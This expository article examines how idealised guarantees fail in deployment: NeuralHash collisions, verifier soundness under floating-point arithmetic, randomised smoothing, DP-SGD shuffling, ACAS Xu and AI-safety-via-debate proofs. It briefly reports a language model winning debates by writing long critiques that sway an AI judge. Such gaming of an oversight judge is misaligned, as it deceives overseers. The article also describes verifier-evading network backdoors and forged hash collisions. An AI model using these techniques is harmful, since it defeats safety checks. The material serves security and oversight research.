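Even if H were a random oracle, two photos with the same NeuralHash would give it the same input and produce the same point, so Apple could open both uploads or neither. NeuralHash collisions break a separate premise, that different pictures get different hashes, so they aren't evidence against the random oracle model. Without that premise, the theorem about hashes guarantees little about anyone's photos.

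Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described how it computes a hash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). A network with 1.8 million parameters turns a resized photo into 128 numbers. Apple trained it to give similar numbers for altered copies of one image and different numbers for different images. A fixed matrix then combines the 128 numbers into 96 sums, and each bit of the hash is 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the first three sums are 0.8, −2.1 and 0.05, the hash begins 1, 0, 1. Compressing the photo slightly might change the sums to 0.7, −2.0 and 0.02 without changing the bits.

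The output of a cryptographic hash function has to change completely when one pixel of a photo changes. But NeuralHash can't behave like a random function on photos, because it would then miss every resized copy.

NeuralHash doesn't quite behave like a function. A developer quoted in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* says that rounding errors build up through more than 200 layers, so different devices can compute hashes of the same image that differ by a few bits. When ordinary code replaces a random oracle, everyone still gets the same output for the same input, and the protocol relies on this because it finds only exact matches.

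### Collisions made on purpose

Apple announced the system on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*. On 18 August, Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported that someone had found the algorithm in an existing version of iOS and that it already had a first collision. According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that people had analysed a generic version, not the final one.

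Later that year, Struppek and colleagues showed how easily anyone who has the network can make collisions. For an ideal 96-bit hash, finding an input with a given hash takes about 2^96 attempts, and a near miss doesn't help in choosing the next one. With NeuralHash, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects each of the 96 sums. The attack starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to push the sums with the wrong sign past zero, while penalizing visible changes.

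They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the database and tried to alter 10,000 other images so that each one's hash matched the closest hash in the database. They succeeded with about 91% of the images, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most altered images had some patches of colour, often hard to notice.

An attacker also needs a hash from the database to frame someone this way. Apple kept the database secret, but Educated Guesswork pointed out that an attacker who has an image known to be in it can compute its hash. The same post argued that the first collision changed little, because experts already expected such attacks and Apple had planned for them.

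### Collisions nobody made

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested whether ordinary photos collide by accident, without altering images to force a match or using any knowledge of the network. With an ideal 96-bit hash, it should take about 2^48 images before two share a hash, because they form about 2^95 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2^-96.

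They hashed photos without people from the PASS dataset and 202,599 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. They also made four blurred versions of the portraits, since abusers often blur faces to hide their identity. When two images shared a hash, they checked whether a person would consider them the same picture, and counted doubtful cases in NeuralHash's favour.

| Images | Bits outside the 35–65% range | Images needed if bits were independent | Images before the first false match | Near-duplicates missed |
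|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 of 96 | 2^47.8 | None found | – |
| Faces | 30 | 2^43.5 | 2^16.1 | 64.7% |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | 2^41.1 | 2^15.2 | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | 49 | 2^38.9 | 2^16.1 | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 2^37.5 | 2^12.6 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | 2^34.1 | 2^11.6 | 47.3% |

The second column counts the bits that are 1 for fewer than 35% or more than 65% of images. An ideal bit is 1 for half of them. The third column gives the expected number of images before the first collision, given these biases and assuming the bits are otherwise independent. For unblurred faces, the biases reduce this number from 2^48 to 2^43.5, but the first collision came after only 2^16.1, or about 70,000 images.

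Most of the loss therefore comes from bits that depend on one another. For example, a 96-bit hash made of 32 random bits, each written three times, is no better than a 32-bit hash, even though every bit is 1 half the time. To detect such dependence, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each pair of bits agreed. For photos without people, 0.22% of the pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. The figure was 14% for faces and 48% for heavily blurred faces.

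The number of pairs per collision gives the hash's effective length. About 2^16 images form 2^16 · 2^16/2 = 2^31 pairs, so if one of those pairs collides, the function acts like a random hash of roughly 31 bits. One early collision could be luck, but the whole collection has 12 false matches in about 20.5 billion pairs, or one in 1.7 billion, which corresponds to a similar 30.7 bits.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million such faces, 5.5% would share a hash with a different image in the collection. This rate rises as the collection grows. It isn't the chance that a photo matches Apple's database, which depends on what the database contains.

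NeuralHash also misses many copies. CelebA contains at least 4,629 images that duplicate or closely resemble others, and about 65% of them didn't produce the match they should have. Accepting hashes that differ in a few bits would catch more copies but would also produce more false matches.

CelebA is a narrow sample, mostly frontal portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to CSAM and say that real error rates may be somewhat lower. Apple reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and said it was investigating solutions. It had cancelled the scanning plan in December 2022, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. A newer version, which appeared around the end of 2023, also had 12 false matches among unblurred faces and more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

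Such failures can also occur without training. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies use to find CSAM, computes a 1,152-bit hash with ordinary image processing. It counts two images as matching if their hashes are close enough. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended. The stricter one produced one false match among the unblurred faces and missed 24% of near-duplicates. The looser one produced 32 false matches and missed 18%.

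### Testing "one in one trillion"

Apple (2021) promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in one trillion. It had compared 100 million innocent photos with the real database and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of one in a million per photo, which is 33 times the measured rate, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It then assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest in existence, and arrived at a threshold of 30 matching photos.

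If errors are independent, a library of n photos with error rate p has λ = np false matches on average, and

Pr[30 or more false matches] ≈ e^-λ (λ^30/30! + λ^31/31! + …).

For 100,000 photos and a rate of one in a million, λ is 0.1 and the probability is about 3 × 10^-63. The probability reaches one in a trillion when λ is about 5.8, at a library of 5.8 million photos. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* noted that Apple's figures imply a library size but didn't calculate it. The post called the procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody is attacking the system. The calculation does leave a wide margin if the errors are independent.

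False matches may not be independent, because people take many photos of the same thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a library contains 50 nearly identical photos of one sunset, all with the same hash. Each photo still has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, but either all 50 match or none do. The protocol would count all 50, because it counts photos by identifier and allows photos with different identifiers to share a hash. The account therefore passes the threshold with probability at least one in a million, a million times Apple's limit.

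NeuralHash often gives near-duplicates different hashes, so this illustration exaggerates the risk. But even if only one false match in a hundred spread to 30 photos in the group, the probability would be one in 100 million, still 10,000 times the limit. Apple could remove this kind of dependence by merging near-duplicates before counting them.

Merging wouldn't help if some kinds of photo have a much higher error rate than others. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike. Suppose that 3,000 of the 100 million test photos were of a kind that matches falsely one time in 1,000. They would produce three false matches on average, which is the number Apple found. But someone with 50,000 photos of that kind could expect 50 false matches.

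The results for faces suggest that such differences can be large. As an illustration, suppose the database held 200,000 hashes. Apple's test would then have made 2 × 10^13 comparisons and found one false match per seven trillion. Pairs of CelebA faces collided about 4,000 times as often. If a library and the database both resembled CelebA, each photo would have about a one in 8,600 chance of a false match. The table compares these hypothetical cases for a library of 100,000 photos.

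| Assumed errors | Chance of 30 or more false matches |
|---|---|
| Independent, one in a million per photo | 3 × 10^-63 |
| Independent, one in 8,600 per photo | About 1 in 180,000 |
| One in a million per photo, with one group of 50 that match together | About 1 in a million |
| One in a million per photo, with 2,000 such groups | About 1 in 500 |

These numbers show that the promised figure depends mostly on how errors cluster within one person's library, but they don't estimate how often Apple's system would have failed. Apple's test measured the average error rate over many photos, and such a test can't reveal clustering unless it also records which photos come from the same library.

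### Apple's other safeguards

The threshold protects against isolated errors, but an attacker who can forge one matching image can forge 30. Apple therefore planned to use a second perceptual hash, on its own servers, to check low-resolution versions of the photos NeuralHash had matched against the database. Human reviewers would then look at the photos that matched again, and only they could disable an account and report its owner.

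The second hash helps only if images that collide under NeuralHash rarely collide under the second hash too. Educated Guesswork gives the extreme example of a second hash computed from the first, which would repeat every collision. A hash built on different features might be much better, but the post asked Apple to publish statistics on how much the two hashes overlap. The second hash also has to stay secret, or an attacker could make images that match both.

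Forsyth (2021), a computer vision researcher to whom Apple had shown its test results, concluded in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* that harmless users were highly unlikely to lose privacy and that human review would keep any false alert from reaching the police. Human review protects strongly against false reports, but it protects privacy less, because reviewers have already seen a version of someone's private photos by the time they reject a match.

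### Learned Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that programs use to avoid slow searches. It consists of an array of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. To add an item, the program hashes it with each function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. The filter accepts an item as a possible member if all its bits are 1. It never rejects a member, but it sometimes accepts a nonmember because other items have set the same bits. With ten bits per item and seven random hash functions, this happens for about 0.8% of nonmembers. This rate applies to any nonmember chosen without knowledge of the hash functions or the filter's earlier answers.

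In 2018, Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed putting a trained classifier in front of the filter. The program accepts every item that the classifier scores above some cutoff. An ordinary Bloom filter stores the members that score too low, so the program still never misses a member. If the members have something in common, as the addresses of malicious websites may, this can save a lot of memory.

Let a be the share of outsiders that the classifier accepts and b the error rate of the ordinary filter behind it. The combined rate of false positives is

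a + (1 − a)b.

If a and b are both 0.5%, for example, the total is about 1%. But a depends on which outsiders people ask about, so it has no fixed value. Michael Mitzenmacher, a computer scientist at Harvard, pointed this out the same year and showed that a test on sample queries gives a reliable estimate if later queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who learns which web addresses score highly can send only those, and then every query is a false positive.

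The same limit applies to learned hash functions for storing data in tables, which use a model of the data to spread items evenly. If the model was fitted to numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all the numbers that arrive lie between 0.50 and 0.51, they all go into 1% of the table.

Ordinary Bloom filters can be protected against chosen queries. Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev showed in 2015 that scrambling each item with a secret key before hashing it is enough, because an attacker then can't tell which items will collide. A learned filter can't protect its classifier this way, since scrambling the items would destroy the patterns the classifier has learned to recognise.

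## Do mathematical guarantees for neural networks survive deployment?

A proof about a neural network can idealise things much more ordinary than a hash function. It may treat computer arithmetic as exact, random numbers as perfectly random, or a whole flight as a single decision. Researchers have examined four such guarantees, and each can fail when real software replaces the ideal. Correcting for the error can save two of the theorems, but the other two needed new proofs.

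### Robustness verified with exact numbers

A classifier is robust around an image if it still chooses the same class whenever each pixel changes by at most some limit, such as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier tries to prove this for one image at a time. A sound verifier never certifies an image around which the classifier isn't robust.

The proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

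Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for images where they change the network's answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to settle every case exactly. They dimmed an ordinary image until the verifier only just certified it, then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the network's answer. They adjusted that image's pixels at random, by around 10^-7 at a time, until rounding errors changed the answer.

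They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the network. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced a misclassified image inside a region the verifier had marked as safe. One fast but less accurate method of computing the network's layers accounted for 32 of the 82. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported similar violations around unaltered test images, so dimming the images isn't necessary to produce them.

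To allow for rounding errors, a user might verify robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warned that this margin doesn't guarantee robustness, partly because an attacker who chooses the network's weights may be able to magnify the errors.

### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

Some verifiers allow for rounding, but usually only in their own calculations. They correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the deployed network's output can fall outside these bounds, and built networks to exploit the difference.

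Researchers added a small detector to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version of the detector sums 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it again. If the processor works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result is 512. If it starts with 2^24, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0, which activates a backdoor that makes the network answer wrongly. Other detectors respond to different orders of addition or to the number of bits used in the arithmetic. When a backdoor was active, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

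Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive networks in eight deployments, which differed in software, processor and the number of images handled at once. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on all the networks.

| Backdoor | Deployments in which it was active | Verifier set-ups that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (number of bits) | Whichever of 32-bit or 64-bit it targeted | 0 of 10 |
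| Order1 (many orders activate it) | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 (harder to catch) | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers missed Order3 because they added the numbers in an order that gives 512. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since the exact answer is also 512. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, for example because the bounds happened to be wider than necessary.

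Order3 never activated in their tests, so it shows a gap in what the verifiers cover rather than a working attack. The other backdoors worked, but they require an attacker to design the weights and know something about the deployment. This could happen if a company accepts networks from strangers based on a verifier's certificate. An honestly trained network contains no such backdoor, and the danger there is mostly limited to images that the verifier certified by a narrow margin.

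One repair is to have the verifier use the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues proved that standard interval bounds are sound under this condition. Few deployments hold all three fixed. In PyTorch on a GPU, the Order1 backdoor was active when the network processed one image at a time and inactive when it processed ten. A server that varies its batch size could therefore switch a backdoor on and off.

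Another repair is to change the network so that rounding errors can't accumulate. Jia and Rinard suggested restricting weights and intermediate values to fixed grids. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed result is off by less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition.

More recent work tries to verify the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software-checking tools can do this for neural-network code, after earlier attempts gave mixed results. To illustrate the problem, it uses SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their intermediate values. In exact arithmetic SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point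 Execution* (2026) also aims to certify the network as executed.

### A safe radius measured with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of robustness certificate, and it works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Suppose it chooses this class with probability p, which is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

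R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this.

For example, let σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%. Since Φ(2) is about 97.7%, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and an attacker moves the image straight towards it. The original class's share of noisy copies then falls to Φ(1), or 84%, after a move of 0.25, and to 50% after a move of 0.5, where the certificate ends.

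Nobody knows p exactly, so the program uses a sample to calculate a lower bound that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If the network gives all 10,000 noisy copies in a sample the same class, the bound is p ≥ 0.9993 and the radius is about 0.80. The theorem therefore accounts for the limited number of samples, but it still assumes that they are Gaussian.

In practice, the noise comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long stream of bits. Other code then shapes these bits into a Gaussian distribution. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) sabotaged the default generator in NumPy, a popular Python library. NumPy uses one bit in each 64-bit number to set the sign of the noise, and their most effective attack changed this bit so that all the noise was positive.

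This inflates the certificate. Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest way to reach it from the image is to lower one pixel by 0.1. With proper noise and σ = 0.25, a noisy copy keeps the original class with probability Φ(0.4), or 65.5%, and the formula correctly gives a radius of 0.1. If the noise is always positive, every copy moves away from the boundary, so all 10,000 keep the original class and the program certifies a radius of 0.80, eight times the true value.

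Dahiya and colleagues tested the attack on 500 small colour photos. Among photos that kept their predicted class, the certified radius grew at least 1.5-fold for 28%, and 81-fold in the worst case, but shrank for 24%. In earlier measurements by Cohen and colleagues on another set of photos, an attacker who could move an image by 1.5 times the true radius found a misclassified image 17% of the time, and 53% of the time at twice the true radius.

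The sabotage is easy to detect in its extreme form, but milder versions are harder to detect. When the generator made only some of the negative values positive, 9% of radii still grew at least 1.5-fold, and the largest grew 18-fold. NIST's statistical tests for random bits expect a good generator to pass each test on at least 980 of 1,000 streams. In a test that compares the numbers of zeros and ones, the milder version passed on only 299 streams when each was a million bits long. But the pass rates fell sharply only for streams longer than 100,000 bits, so a test that used NIST's recommended minimum of 100 bits could miss the sabotage.

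Testing the noise after the shaping step doesn't catch everything either. One variant, which moved some of the noise closer to zero, passed a standard normality test on 5,000 samples at the 1% level but inflated radii up to sixfold. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests on around 100,000 samples from the final distribution and carefully inspecting the shaping code.

The attacker must control the random number generator. This is a strong assumption, but it has a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in the standard generator Dual EC. A cryptographic generator would help, because its output is designed to be indistinguishable from true randomness, and a certification program that failed more often with it would distinguish the two. But the attacker could still tamper with the shaping step, and many machine-learning programs need random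 numbers faster than such a generator can supply them.

### Private training with shuffled batches

Differential privacy limits what a trained network can reveal about any one record in its training data. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set E of possible results,

Pr[result in E with the first dataset] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in E with the second] + δ.

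With δ close to zero and ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%. With ε = 11, it can multiply the probability by almost 60,000.

The usual method, DP-SGD, splits training into many steps, each using a small batch of records. For each record, the program calculates how that record would change the network's weights, and shortens the change if it exceeds a maximum length. It then sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times that maximum.

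Random batches improve privacy because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. The standard proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most software instead shuffles the records and splits them into batches of equal size, which is faster and simpler. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD acknowledged the difference and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Developers then shuffled their data but reported the privacy guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling.

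In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for a single 10,000-step pass through the data, with δ = 10^-6.

| Noise scale σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

With σ = 0.5 and no shuffling at all, ε is about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost nothing to privacy.

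This is because the other records can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose each batch has 100 records, the target contributes +1, and every other record contributes −1. Before noise is added, every batch without the target sums to −100. The target's batch sums to −98, or to −99 if we blank out the target's contribution. It differs from the other batches either way, and if an attacker finds it, the uncertainty that was supposed to protect the target is gone. With Poisson sampling, the target's presence in a batch doesn't affect which other records join it.

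In this worst case, the attacker sees the result of every step, and the other records are arranged to expose the target. Differential privacy is supposed to hold even then, so the reported values were wrong as guarantees. They don't show how much a particular model leaked, but *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who attacked models trained with shuffling also observed gaps in practice.

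One fix is to run the sampler that the proof describes. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the gap persists over several passes through the data, and gave a practical way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets with many processors.

The other correction is to choose a sampler that is easy to both run and analyse. In balls-and-bins sampling, presented in 2025, each record is assigned to one batch at random, independently of the others. Each record is still used exactly once, as with shuffling, but batch sizes vary and an attacker can no longer use the other records to work out which batch contains the target. Chua and colleagues identified the exact worst case. With T batches, an attacker has to distinguish T independent noise values from the same values with 1 added to a randomly chosen one. They estimated ε by simulation and found that privacy was similar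 to or better than with Poisson sampling in practical settings. The trained models were about as accurate as with shuffling.

Simulation is slow when δ is small, and it gives estimates rather than proven bounds. In 2026, Vitaly Feldman and Moshe Shenfeld replaced it with a numerical method that gives provable bounds. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) found that these bounds almost exactly match the simulations. In October, Feldman and Shenfeld made the method much faster in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026). They report that, for the same noise and average batch size, random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) adds explicit formulas for upper and lower bounds.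 A developer can now get roughly the privacy stated in the old reports, but only by changing the sampler.

### Aircraft advisories checked one at a time

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports no conflict. Its designers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in a large table. To save memory, they proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up about a thousandth of the space.

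These networks became a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the original ten properties, which yield 186 problems, and allows about two minutes per problem. One property requires the system to command a turn if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching.

Such a verified property concerns one output of one network, but in deployment a flight involves a long sequence of advisories. Each advisory moves the aircraft, the new position becomes the next input, and the next advisory may reverse the last one.

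Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They assumed the easiest conditions for the networks, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

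Their method works backwards from the unsafe positions. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the necessary advisory. It repeats this until no positions remain or the aircraft are far enough apart to count as a starting position. To limit the number of cases, the method rounds positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. When it finds an unsafe path, it replays the encounter without rounding.

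Bak and Tran divided the unsafe positions into about 1.27 million groups and usually found a real failure within a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft started to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°.

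Random simulation is a poor way to find these failures. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 unsafe encounters per 1.5 million simulations. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and the altitude gap was closing, they found fewer than one per ten million. In 150 million simulations of each kind, they found no failure in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 453 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

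The safety proof applies when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is less than a fifth of its permitted range of speeds. It covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. Rounding would also avoid much of the trouble with floating-point arithmetic, because the verifier only has to run the networks on a finite list of inputs and doesn't have to reason about their internal calculations.

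The networks were an early prototype, so these failures aren't evidence about the system that aircraft carry today. Researchers still use similar prototypes in seeking a way to certify compressed tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies one proposal on two open-source systems, one for horizontal advisories and one for vertical.

### Which theorems can an error term save?

An error term works when the real object stays close to the ideal one and someone can prove how close. Floating-point arithmetic meets this condition if the precision is known. The standard bound on the error from adding n numbers, in any order, is about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^-24 in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 10, the error is at most about 0.0006.

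A verifier could carry such bounds through every layer and certify an image only if the highest-scoring class leads by more than the total error. For the detector with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,026. The possible results then include the 0 that activates the backdoor, so the verifier would not issue a certificate. Jia and Rinard called it extremely challenging to keep the bounds small enough to be useful over many layers.

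Randomised smoothing can also tolerate a known error in its noise. If the real noise changes the probability of any event by at most η, the radius σΦ⁻¹(p − η) is safe. In the example with σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, an η of 0.01 reduces the radius from 0.5 to 0.46. But η applies to the noise for the whole image, and a small colour photo has 3,072 pixel values. An error of 0.001 in each could add up to more than 1, which would make the bound useless. A sabotaged generator would have to be replaced, but this could be done without changing the theorem.

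Shuffling differs too much from Poisson sampling for a guarantee with δ = 10^-6 to carry over by adding a small error term. With 10,000 batches, Poisson sampling leaves a given record out of every batch about 37% of the time, while shuffling always uses it once. The proof for unshuffled data also covers shuffling, but it gives an ε of 10.997, where developers had reported less than 2. Researchers had to change the sampler and prove a new theorem about it to get a useful figure.

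The verified properties of ACAS Xu don't involve the aircraft's next position, so even knowing the exact error in each advisory wouldn't be enough to rule out collisions. Bak and Tran therefore had to analyse whole encounters. They hoped to prove that the system was safe, but found collisions for most of the permitted speeds.

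## What do proofs about overseeing AI assume about the judge?

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a human or weaker AI system decides who won, with the aim of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In theory, a judge who can check one small step can settle questions that nobody could work through directly, but the theorems assume that the judge checks this step correctly. In a 2026 experiment, a language model trained to criticise wrong answers began to win almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge, which was also a language model.

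### A judge who checks one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the debate game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks a winner. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

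Suppose Alice is asked how many prime numbers are below 1,024. The right answer is 172, but she says 173. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and claims 97 below 512 and 76 above. Bob says the second count is wrong, so Alice has to split that half again. After ten rounds they are disputing a single number, perhaps Alice's claim that 1,023 is prime, and the judge finds that it is divisible by 3. The judge has only added a few figures and tested one number. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to attack. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a short debate can cover a range far too large for the judge to search.

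In general, let H be the judge's algorithm, which reads the question q and all the statements and accepts or rejects Alice's answer. Alice wins with optimal play if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

This means that she has an opening x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts. Under optimal play, both debaters find a winning move whenever one exists, however much computation that takes. This form can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Each such problem therefore has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. With a single debater, the judge could only check a written proof, which covers the class NP.

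The theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, but a real supervisor has to use the people or models available. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". They expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but didn't know whether people reach it.

### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, because nobody can write down an algorithm for deciding questions such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw. An algorithm M takes T steps, some of which query the oracle. M could be a written plan for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. The debaters can also query the oracle, which represents AI systems being able to predict human verdicts accurately. The theorems limit how often the judge has to ask actual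 people.

In one protocol, Alice writes out every step of M's computation, Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more time than M takes to run, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 theorem put no such limit on the honest debater's work.

The table gives the bounds when M uses S units of memory and each question to the oracle has length l. Under cross-examination, the judge reads only selected parts of the debate, and each side can question separate copies of a debater that don't see one another's answers.

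| Human judgement | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Random, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The last row allows for disagreement between people. If 75% of raters would call a study flawed, the oracle returns "flawed" with probability 75%. Alice states a probability for each answer, and if Bob disputes one, the judge puts the question to many raters and compares the results.

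Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being right. If the probability that each step is right falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. The theorem therefore assumes that M is K-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of M's conclusion changes by less than Kε. Under this condition, an honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

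In the 1,000-step example, K is about 1,000, so K² is about a million and checking every step would take less work. Even with K close to 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The result describes how the work grows with T, and is far from a practical estimate of how much work is needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof checker Lean, with different constants.

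The Lipschitz condition also allows some trained models to replace the human judge. If a model's probabilities are within ε of the human ones on every question, M's conclusion changes by less than Kε. But ε depends on the model's largest error, so a model that is nearly always right but badly wrong on a few questions has a large ε, and a dishonest debater would steer the debate towards those questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions.

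### What a black box takes away

The 2023 paper uses two debaters partly because proofs with a single prover lose much of their power when a computation can query a black box. Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with such interactive proofs.

This equality helped to refute the random oracle hypothesis, which Bennett and Gill proposed in 1981. The hypothesis essentially holds that if a relationship between two complexity classes is true with almost every oracle, it is also true without one. It seemed reasonable because a random oracle has no structure that could favour either class. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992), Chang, Chor and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ with almost every oracle. Others had already found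 counterexamples, but this one concerned two standard classes.

Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers 1 on an odd or an even number of n-bit strings. A machine with little memory but plenty of time can query all 2^n strings and keep track of the parity, but a polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose n is 100, the verifier makes a million queries, and a prover correctly convinces it that the number is odd. Changing the oracle's answer on one typical string makes the number even, but the verifier queries that string with probability of only about 10^-24, so the same prover almost certainly still convinces it that the number is odd.

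Shamir's proof avoids this problem because, without an oracle, the verifier knows the computation's code and can turn it into polynomials to test at random points, as in sumcheck. An oracle is defined only on strings of zeros and ones, so the verifier has no values to test at other points.

Public code therefore helps the verifier here, although it helps the attacker in the signature scheme of Canetti and colleagues. Results with a random oracle can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. They can also depend on exactly how terms are defined. The usual definition of IP requires a verifier to accept true statements with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. Chang and colleagues showed that if both thresholds are 1/2, one prover is enough for PSPACE with every oracle.

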